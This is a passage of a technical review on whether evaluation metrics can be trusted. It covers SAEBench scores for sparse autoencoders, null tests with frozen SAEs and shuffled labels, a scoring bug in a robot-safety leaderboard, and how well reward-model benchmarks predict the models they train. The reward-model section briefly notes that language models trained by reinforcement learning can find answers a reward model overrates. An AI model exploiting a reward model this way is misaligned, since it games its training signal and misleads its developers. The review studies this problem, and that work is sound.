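The last column answers a practical question. A developer scores two SAEs once each and sees a gap. How large must the gap be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation? If one score has variance σ², the difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2 × σ. With σ known exactly, luck would produce a gap above 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, only 5% of the time. But Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs. The t-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for that uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

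smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For TPP at top-50, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.021, or 0.083, while the mean score is only 0.094. A competing SAE would need to score about 0.177, nearly double the mean, before a single run of each could show that it was better. At top-10, the mean is 0.025 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.039, so even a score of zero would not be reliably lower.

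Averaging several runs of each SAE helps, though less than the paper states. The paper gives thresholds of roughly 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but its own formula, t × s × √(2/runs), gives about 2.3s and 1.5s. On TPP at top-50, two SAEs' scores would still need to differ by about 0.048 after three runs of each.

Developers also can't safely apply these thresholds to another model. Chanin repeated the reruns on three more SAEs and says the standard deviations vary up to about twofold. That is true for SCR at top-10, but for TPP at top-50 the standard deviations in his tables range from 0.003 on a Llama SAE to 0.025 on a smaller Gemma one. Five runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation, but the error isn't large enough to explain an eightfold difference.

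RAVEL's cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018 across runs. If they varied independently, their average, the disentangle score, would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it has one of 0.001. The two scores must therefore move in opposite directions, because some runs change the target fact more forcefully and also disturb other facts more. A developer who compares SAEs on cause alone may only be measuring how a particular run traded one score against the other.

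Reruns detect only the randomness that the seed controls. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed other parts of the autointerp procedure, including the text collection, the sample of example texts, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, for all four scoring methods and both language models tested.

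They also found that the average score can be stable even when scores for individual latents are not. For the method closest to SAEBench's, the average score on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But when they drew new example texts from the same collection, stable differences between latents explained only 18% of the variance on one model and 7% on the other. Autointerp's low noise in Chanin's table therefore helps someone comparing whole SAEs, but it doesn't mean an auditor can reliably pick out the ten most interpretable latents.

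### Following the scores through training

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing, as with unlearning metrics, so Chanin next checked whether the scores improve as an SAE trains. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, saved 28 checkpoints of each, and fitted a line to each score over training, excluding the first 100 million tokens.

TPP rose for all four SAEs at top-10 but fell for all four at top-50 and above, by as much as 0.062 per billion tokens at top-500. SCR also fell for all four SAEs at top-50 and above, and for both BatchTopK SAEs at top-10.

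Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), who invented the two scores, had used the same kind of check in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* and got the opposite result. Both scores rose on average during training, which they offered as evidence that the scores worked. But their SAEs trained on only about 200 million tokens, and SCR reached 85% of its final value in the first 20 million. Chanin's lines begin after 100 million. Both results could be right if the scores climb steeply at first and then slowly decline, although the two studies also used different layers and SAE designs. An early climb shows that a score can be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a nearly untrained one, which is much easier than ranking two finished SAEs.

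How the inventors chose N may also have contributed. They raised it until the SAEs in their study differed significantly, and used up to 50 latents in their main results. This procedure finds a setting that separates SAEs, but that setting may not rank the better ones higher.

Chanin found that a partly trained SAE can outscore the same SAE after more training. He takes these declines to imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but his analysis leaves out the untrained checkpoint, so it doesn't support that conclusion. The declines look bad for the metric, but they could in principle reflect real damage to the SAE. Training directly rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and sparsity can work against clean concepts, as the way SAEs merge "red" and "colored" shows.

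*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to expect every good score to rise. It compares SAEs trained separately on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, with the same number of training steps. SCR, RAVEL and autointerp scores did not rise steadily with more data, and TPP barely changed. But the latents changed a lot. In one BatchTopK setup, 2% of the latents in the 5-million-token SAE closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% in the 50-million-token SAE. The scores did not reflect this change, but nobody knows whether it was an improvement, since the 500-million-token SAE is only a reference point, not ground truth.

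### Telling similar SAEs apart

Developers usually compare small changes to one design, so Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting. Each variant had three training runs with different seeds, and each run supplied nine checkpoints after a warm-up period. That makes 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 scores per metric, whose variation he split into three parts:

- V_variant is the variance of the four variants' average scores.
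- V_seed is the variance between training runs of the same variant, averaged over the variants.
- V_checkpoint is the variance between checkpoints of the same run, averaged over the runs.

A metric that is useful for choosing between variants should have a large V_variant compared with the total:

variant share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

| Metric | Variant | Checkpoint | Seed |
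|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding error | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

For sparse probing with one latent, retraining the same variant from a new seed changed the score far more than switching variants did. Chance alone can produce a small variant share, so Chanin simulated 5,000 sets of 108 random scores. The share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand sets. Only seven of the 34 metrics he checked had a share above 0.20. Four of them measure basic properties such as reconstruction error, and the other three are sae-probes with k = 1, sae-probes with k = 5, and RAVEL disentangle.

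The simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, but checkpoints from the same training run share the effects of its seed. Even if only the seed affected a metric, the variants' averages would differ by chance because each covers just three runs. V_variant would then be about a third of V_seed, and the variant share would be about 0.25, which is above Chanin's threshold. Comparing V_variant directly with V_seed is a better test. On that test, the odds that seed variation explains the result are around one in a hundred or lower for the two sae-probes scores, but roughly one in ten for RAVEL disentangle. RAVEL disentangle's rankings of the four variants also agreed poorly across seeds, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.20, so its place among the seven is doubtful.

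The variant share can also make a metric look noisier than it is. TPP at top-500 has a variant share of only 0.05, but its rankings from different seeds correlated at 0.87. Almost all of its variation is between checkpoints, and some of that is its steady decline during training, which the formula counts as noise. Chanin acknowledges the same bias for metrics that improve steadily.

On nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR and TPP at top-10, each of the three seeds had a different winning variant. If each seed's winner were picked at random from the four variants, all three would differ 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics. A developer should expect results like these nine from metrics with little signal, and Chanin doesn't treat them as separate evidence.

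He also measured how far the metrics agree, using the Spearman correlation between every pair of rankings. The average was +0.44 for the four SAEs of different designs and +0.08 for the four similar variants. Sparse probing with one latent and with ten, which are nominally the same test, correlated at −0.4 on the similar variants. Individual correlations mean little with only four SAEs to rank. The averages are more informative because they cover many pairs, although many of those pairs consist of the same score computed with different settings.

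### Synthetic activations with known features

None of these checks can show whether a score measures the right thing. To test this, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which replaces the language model with a generator whose concepts, or features, are all known. The generator has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space.

To make one activation, the generator first draws a random number for every feature and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold. Common features have low thresholds, and some of the random numbers are correlated, so certain features tend to appear together. Next comes a hierarchy. The generator arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can stay on only if its parent is on, as "dog" requires "animal". No two children of the same parent can be on together. Each remaining feature gets a random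 strength c_i, and the activation is the sum of the active directions d_i plus a constant:

a = Σ c_i d_i + b

About 34 features are active at a time. The SAE trains on the sums and never sees the directions.

Two scores then compare the SAE with the true features. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each latent's direction with a different true feature's direction, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages their absolute cosine similarities. It is 1 if every latent points exactly along a true feature. The *F1 score* measures how well a latent's activity matches the presence of its feature. If a latent is active 100 times, 80 of them when its feature is present, and the feature occurs 160 times, then its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.62.

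Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because real SAEs probably also have too few. He assumed the SAEs would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and used the rest as a control, since a benchmark score based on features an SAE hasn't learned shouldn't track its quality. He then rebuilt sparse probing, TPP and SCR with synthetic tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is active. The check doesn't cover autointerp, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real model.

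The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with MCC across the 35 SAEs.

| Score | Features in the dictionary | Features outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, k = 16 | +0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP, top-10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP, top-500 | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| SCR, top-10 | +0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, top-100 | −0.15 | not tested |
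| SCR, top-500 | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing scores track an SAE's true quality and are mostly unaffected by the features that shouldn't affect them. But the scores saturate easily. On single features with k = 16, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP scores track quality more closely on features outside the dictionary than on features inside it, which is the reverse of what they should do.

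These correlations may partly reflect the number of active latents. As SAEs become less sparse, MCC tends to hold steady or rise, while F1 falls for most designs. A score that only tracked the number of active latents would therefore correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1. TPP at top-500 fits this pattern, with correlations of +0.60 and −0.49, and Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that TPP favors unusually dense SAEs. Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure, which would let TPP pass at this setting. Sparse probing on combined features is more convincing because it correlates positively with both, at +0.87 and +0.51. Comparing SAEs at the same level of sparsity would test more directly whether a score reflects more than the number of active latents.

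SCR at top-10 also correlates positively with both measures, at +0.65 and +0.41. Its most surprising failure came in a different test, for which Chanin built a *perfect oracle*, an SAE whose latents are exactly the first 4,096 true features, active at exactly the right times. No SAE of that size could represent those features better, yet SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin doesn't explain why, but the fixed N may be responsible. The oracle needs only one latent for a single unwanted feature, so a test that removes ten also deletes nine accurate latents for other features, some of which the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents could do better on this test. The same reasoning could explain why the correlation falls to −0.64 when the test removes 500 latents, about an eighth of the dictionary.

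An oracle is a strong test because it needs no correlation and no large pool of SAEs. If even one perfect case gets a mediocre score, something is wrong with the metric or the way it was set up. A high score is weaker evidence that the metric works, since a bad metric can still get the perfect case right.

Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often or how strongly the features fire, a swing he considers too large to be noise. But each correlation came from only five trained SAEs, and unrelated rankings of five items often correlate at 0.5 or more in either direction, so the swing is weaker evidence than the oracle.

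### When the checks disagree about a score

TPP at top-500 is fairly repeatable, ranks similar variants consistently and correlates with MCC, but it falls during training and seems to give dense SAEs higher scores. These results are compatible, because a score that accurately measured density would also be repeatable and would separate SAEs that differ in density. Only a check that varies quality and density separately could show that a score measures density rather than quality.

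SCR at top-10 is harder to judge. It has moderate noise and correlates well with the truth on the main synthetic data, but it can't separate similar variants and it underrates a perfect SAE. A score can rank mediocre SAEs correctly and still be wrong about near-perfect ones, and no trained SAE is good enough to reveal the problem.

Chanin recommends dropping both TPP and SCR. The evidence against TPP is strong at every setting people use, but the evidence against SCR depends more on N. Some of the worst results come from top-500, where Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their own patterns break down. At their preferred top-20, the smallest reliable difference is about 0.031 on a score of 0.263. They report that Matryoshka SAEs lead other designs by 30 to 40% on SCR, which would be a gap of at least 0.08, too large to be rerun noise. Matryoshka SAEs also have the best MCC and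 F1 on the synthetic data. SCR may be adequate for detecting large differences between designs but useless for the small ones that developers mostly test.

Dropping both scores would also leave RAVEL as the only one of the six that tests an SAE's decoder, and SAEBench supports RAVEL only for Gemma models. Anyone who wants to change a model's behavior through SAE latents depends on the decoder. In another control, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and RAVEL disentangle from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp hardly moved because they never use the decoder, so the audit's most reliable score can't be used to detect a broken one.

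The audit's training checks cover only one layer of one language model, and the four SAEs of different designs had only one training run each. Three seeds per variant is the minimum for splitting the variance, so the estimated shares are imprecise. The synthetic data rest on the same assumption as SAEs, that concepts are directions that add up, which may not hold in real models. The synthetic version of sparse probing uses its own tasks, so it supports the method behind sae-probes but doesn't test whether the 113 datasets in sae-probes are good.

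The benchmark's other maintainers do not appear to have published a reply. Their package guide, SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, predates the audit and lists SCR and TPP with the other scores. It recommends comparing designs at several levels of sparsity, which addresses part of the problem. If two designs were equally good, one of them would win at all six of SAEBench's levels only about once in 32 tries, assuming independent noise. But repeated wins can't correct a score that favors the wrong SAE. Papers published since the audit have continued to use both scores, including one by Ghosh and colleagues in October 2026 and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) a month later.

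## Null tests with random parts and corrupted labels

Chanin's oracle tests a metric on an SAE that is as good as possible. In a null test, researchers instead remove the property that a metric should reward and run the metric on what is left. If the score stays high, a high score doesn't prove that the property is present. If the score drops, the metric has met only a minimum requirement, since the scores of many bad metrics would drop too.

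In interpretability, these tests go back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues studied saliency maps, which are images that highlight the pixels behind a classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, and in a separate test retrained it on shuffled labels. Maps from one popular method, guided backpropagation, barely changed when the weights became random, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the method can't explain what a classifier has learned.

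### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Training should give meaningful values to both an SAE's encoder, which activates the latents, and its decoder, which holds their directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which one of the two parts was partly or wholly stuck at random values:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
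- With a **near-frozen decoder**, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the encoder's weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

Korznikov and colleagues compared the frozen versions with fully trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens and 73,728 latents for each SAE. The frozen versions scored 0.87 on interpretability (autointerp), against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (RAVEL's disentangle score). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs.

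The headline figures take the best frozen version for each metric. The full results for the BatchTopK design, with about 160 latents active per token, are more mixed:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Near-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

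Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. No frozen version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder, which scores 0.69 on probing, does badly on causal editing.

The scores also look closer than they are because a probe that guesses gets 0.5 rather than zero. An edit that does nothing should also get about 0.5 on causal editing, because it changes neither the target fact (a cause score of 0) nor the other facts (an isolation score of 1). The frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 is 87% of the trained SAE's on probing but only 25% on causal editing.

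One failed training run supports this reading. On Llama-3-8B, an SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. The trained SAEs on Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma barely beat an edit that does nothing, so we learn little about the metric when a frozen SAE matches them. Of the three comparisons, only the one on layer 12 is informative.

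Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests are also evidence against a simple tie. With three training runs per SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Three runs are too few for the other comparisons to show that the versions perform equally well.

### What the frozen SAEs could still learn

A null test works only if the null case lacks the property being measured. The interpretability and sparse probing metrics don't depend on the decoder, as Chanin's shuffled decoder showed. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, so high scores on these two metrics are not very surprising. Freezing the encoder gives a better null for them, and it scores lower on both. It has the lowest probing accuracy in the table, and only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7 on interpretability.

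The near-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction d at the 0.8 limit can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. (The coefficients' squares must add up to 1.) If training makes u a real concept, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a near-frozen direction has almost no chance of matching a given concept exactly, but a partial match may be enough to edit a fact.

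They also tried stricter limits, and the causal editing score fell as the room for learning shrank:

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Largest learned part | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.562 |

The last row differs slightly from the 0.554 above because it uses the same kind of random start as the other rows. Korznikov and colleagues describe the scores at the three looser limits as largely stable. The differences between those scores are small enough to be noise, but the drop to 0.562 is too large. Causal editing therefore seems to respond to learned directions, although it can't distinguish a partly learned direction from a fully learned one.

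### Good reconstruction without the right features

The case against explained variance is stronger, because Korznikov and colleagues tested the metric on synthetic activations with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each activation. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data and so favored recovering the true features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

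When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for every input, recovered 43%.

The SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, but these were mainly the most common ones. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE could reconstruct much of the data from those alone.

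That explanation doesn't work for the simpler version of the experiment, in which all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, so they could be found. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of them but still explained about 67% of the variance, a respectable reconstruction score.

The exact recovery rates probably depend on how the SAEs were trained. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, their Matryoshka SAEs came last of the four designs, although other Matryoshka SAEs had done best on the same data.

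### Missing and extra labels

A frozen SAE might really be almost as good as a trained one, so similar scores don't prove that a metric is faulty. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by starting with a correct explanation and making it worse. The paper studies metrics that score short descriptions, such as "pets", of what activates a neuron.

Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and someone shows the network six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. *Recall* is the share of activating pictures that fit the description. *Precision* is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

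| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 0.80 |
| Pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.67 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" the same perfect score as "pet". Only F1 scores the correct description, "pet", above both alternatives. This matters because researchers often show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this procedure measures only recall, so a vague description can get a perfect score.

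Their two tests apply the same idea by changing labels at random. The *missing-labels test* takes the list of inputs that fit the correct description and deletes about half of them, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in each test. It must pass on both real neurons and simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

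Five of 18 metrics passed: F1, intersection over union (the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one), Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). On real neurons, recall never fell when labels were added, and precision fell for only 46% of neurons when labels were removed.

AUC failed the extra-labels test, mainly because of neurons that are rarely active. Suppose 10 inputs in 10,000 activate a neuron, and the test adds 10 wrong labels to the 10 correct ones. Half of the labels are now wrong, and F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. But the 10 errors are a tiny fraction of the 9,990 inputs that don't activate the neuron, so AUC falls only from 1 to 0.9995. The AUCs for unlearning metrics don't have this problem, since their two pools are the same size.

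The interpretability score in the frozen-SAE experiments can be high even when a latent's description is too broad. The score is a language model's accuracy at using the description to distinguish 50 texts that activate the latent from 50 that don't. This is equivalent to balanced accuracy, which failed the extra-labels test. Suppose a latent is active on one text in 10,000, and its description fits that text and 1% of the others. The accuracy would be about 0.995, although only about one in a hundred texts that fit the description would activate the latent. Some frozen SAEs may therefore have high interpretability scores because their descriptions are too broad.

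Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient. They also tested the metrics on neurons with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.877, and the metrics that had passed took all the top places. But F1, which passed, scored only slightly higher (0.814) than precision, which failed (0.804). The tests rule out clearly biased metrics but are less useful for choosing among the rest.

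### A robot that never moves

Null tests can also catch programming errors in a safety benchmark. VLA-Arena is a public leaderboard for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It reports each model's task completion rate and a safety cost, which rises by 10 for violations such as making an object fall. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, November 2026) compared two versions of the software that calculates this cost.

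Jiang used a *null policy*, which never moves the robot, so nothing should fall. The older version still counted teapots as fallen in 86.7% of trials. In tasks with stationary obstacles, it counted all 1,950 objects it checked as fallen. The newer version made no such mistake in 5,720 trials.

The older version compares each object with a stored starting position, and the stored positions were wrong. For teapots, the software saved a random rotation and then reset the scene without updating the saved value. For the stationary obstacles, it stored a height about 7 cm too high, so an object resting normally on the table seemed to have dropped.

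The software charged for falls only when the robot completed its task, which turned the error into a penalty for success. On one set of tasks with moving obstacles, the false charge averaged 6.85 per success. If successes are spread evenly over the tasks, a model that succeeds 89.4% of the time pays about 6.1 per attempt, and one that succeeds 36% of the time pays about 2.5. Those are the success rates of two models called π0 and SmolVLA. Jiang scored the same recorded attempts with both versions:

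| Model | Success rate | Cost, older version | Cost, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 89.4% | 6.36 | 1.08 |
| SmolVLA | 36.0% | 3.92 | 15.3 |

The older version makes SmolVLA look safer and the newer one makes π0 look safer, although both score the same robot movements. Without the penalty for falls, the older version shows no clear difference between the models. The newer version instead penalizes failed attempts, with penalties of 23.7 for SmolVLA and 7.0 for π0, mostly for touching obstacles, compared with about 0.4 for either model's successful attempts.

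The developers had labelled the revision a "non-breaking" bug fix. Scores for 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries are consistent with the older version. Jiang recommends running null policies automatically whenever the scoring software changes. These runs take little compute because they need neither a trained model nor a GPU.

A null policy can't reveal violations that the software misses. Software that never recorded a violation would also make no mistakes in 5,720 trials. The newer version counts a fall only if an object tilts by more than 30 degrees, so an object that drops off a table and lands upright wouldn't count. Jiang doesn't treat the newer version as a validated measure of safety. Developers could also script a robot to knock objects over in several ways and check that the software records a violation each time.

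### Blind metric or weak method

A motionless robot should clearly get no penalty for falls, but the right score for a frozen SAE is less clear. If it does nearly as well as a trained one, the metric may fail to detect what training adds, or training may add little. The two scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

A high null score can also be correct. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. SAEs trained on the random models often had interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on the real models. But a random network still processes "dog" differently from "cat", so a latent that responds only to "dog" can have an accurate description. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared, the scores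 fell almost to chance.

They then measured how many different words activate each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but in the random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. The descriptions did fit the latents, as the interpretability score indicated, but the score couldn't show that the latents reflected anything the model had learned.

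The opposite mistake is to choose a null that is too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) looked for physical concepts inside networks trained to solve equations. Shuffling a concept's values across space and time destroyed the smoothness that even an untrained network's activations have, so every concept beat this null easily. The paper instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as nulls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also suggests partly trained checkpoints, and gives a rule for how many null cases to run. With B cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible.

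To find out whether a metric is blind, researchers need a case where they know the right answer and know that the null lacks it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built such a case for guided backpropagation. They argue that the method failed the original test partly because most of the pictures showed a single object, which both a random network's map and a correct map may highlight. They made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a classifier for which only one of them mattered. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained classifier and both objects for the random one. Although they judged this from example maps, the result suggests that the earlier failure was at least partly due to the task.

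The equivalent test for SAEs would combine Korznikov and colleagues' two experiments. They ran the frozen SAEs only on real activations and used only ordinary SAEs on the synthetic ones. Training the frozen versions on synthetic activations too would show how many true features each version recovers. If the fully trained SAE recovers many more but a metric scores them all about the same, the metric fails to detect the difference. If they all recover about the same number, the similar scores are accurate and full training adds little. TopK would be the best design to start with because it is the only one known to recover most of the features when trained normally.

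A test on synthetic activations would work for explained variance and sparse probing, but not for autointerp or RAVEL, which can't run on them. For those two metrics, researchers could choose a concept with reliable labels, use the labels to find its direction in the model, and score that direction as if it were an SAE latent. If it scored well above both the trained and the frozen SAE, that would show that a better method can score higher, and the small gap between the SAEs would probably be due to the SAEs themselves. If it scored no higher than they did, the problem would more likely be the metric.

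## Whether reward model benchmarks predict the models they train

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train or steer another language model, so a reward model's mistakes can affect everything that model writes. A good reward model should produce a good language model, which gives reward models an obvious validation criterion that sparse autoencoders lack.

Training a language model just to test a reward model is expensive, so developers usually rely on benchmarks. A benchmark contains prompts, each with one better answer and at least one worse one. The reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better answer highest, and its accuracy is the share of prompts it gets right.

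The outside standard depends on how developers use the scores. In *best-of-N*, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model doesn't change. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A common algorithm for this is PPO (proximal policy optimization), usually with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

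### How equal accuracy gives unequal results

Suppose four answers to a prompt have true values of 10, 3, 2 and 1. Three reward models rank them as follows:

| Reward model's ranking, top to bottom | Pairs in the right order | Value of the best-of-4 answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 1, 2 | 5 of 6 | 10 |
| 3, 10, 2, 1 | 5 of 6 | 3 |
| 10, 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 6 | 10 |

Best-of-N depends only on which answer the reward model ranks first, so a model that gets half the pairs wrong can still do perfectly. In best-of-4, swapping the bottom two answers has no effect, while swapping the top two loses most of the value. Counting a prompt as correct only if the best of the four answers ranks first would detect a mistake at the top. But no form of accuracy measures how far apart the scores are, which matters in reinforcement learning.

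### Early tests with gold models and human votes

Researchers can't compute the true value of an answer when it depends on human preferences. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as the imperfect reward models, which gave 90 pairs.

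For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the imperfect model delivered:

share of gain = (J_proxy − J_start) / (J_gold − J_start)

J is the average score the gold model gives a language model's outputs. If J starts at 1.0 and reaches 3.0 when the language model is optimized with the gold model, but 2.5 with the imperfect one, the imperfect model produces 1.5/2.0 of the gold model's improvement, a share of 0.75.

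Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. Wen and colleagues expected the weaker correlation for PPO because it changes the language model more aggressively, and they used no penalty for drifting.

The most informative test pairs also differed between best-of-N and PPO. Accuracy on pairs that contrasted middling answers with poor ones was the best predictor of best-of-N results. PPO results were best predicted by accuracy on pairs that contrasted very good answers with middling ones, probably because PPO pushes the language model toward answers near the top of the range. A benchmark full of obviously bad answers could therefore predict best-of-N results adequately but PPO results poorly.

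Random label flips are a mild flaw. A real reward model is more likely to have a consistent bias, such as giving long answers higher scores, which training can exploit. The gold model also comes from the same base model and data as the models it is used to evaluate, which makes the test partly circular.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It has 16,038 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. It also has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, which programs can check for correctness, so best-of-N can be tested at every N up to 32. A larger N makes it more likely that the answers include a correct one, but also that they include a wrong one the reward model scores highly. On coding problems, many reward models' picks got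 worse beyond a certain N.

To validate the benchmark, Frick and colleagues trained language models with several reward models and had Chatbot Arena visitors vote on the results. They report that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that this training used direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of compared answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model keeps writing new answers and can find ones that the reward model overrates.

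### RewardBench 2 and the lineage effect

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these validation studies. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Apart from that last group, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users, which keeps them separate from the tests later used to evaluate the trained models.

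To test reward models in best-of-N sampling, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, write 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and had each of 113 reward models pick one answer per question. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of the answers they picked. (Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks.) They chose Tulu partly because it is fairly weak, since stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The seven benchmarks cover math, coding, reasoning, factual recall and following instructions, so the 0.87 is not evidence about safety.

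They also used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu with PPO, and scored the results on nine tasks. Tulu started at 54.1. Five of the reward models used the same learning rate and one pass through the data, but differed in the model they started from and the preference data they learned from:

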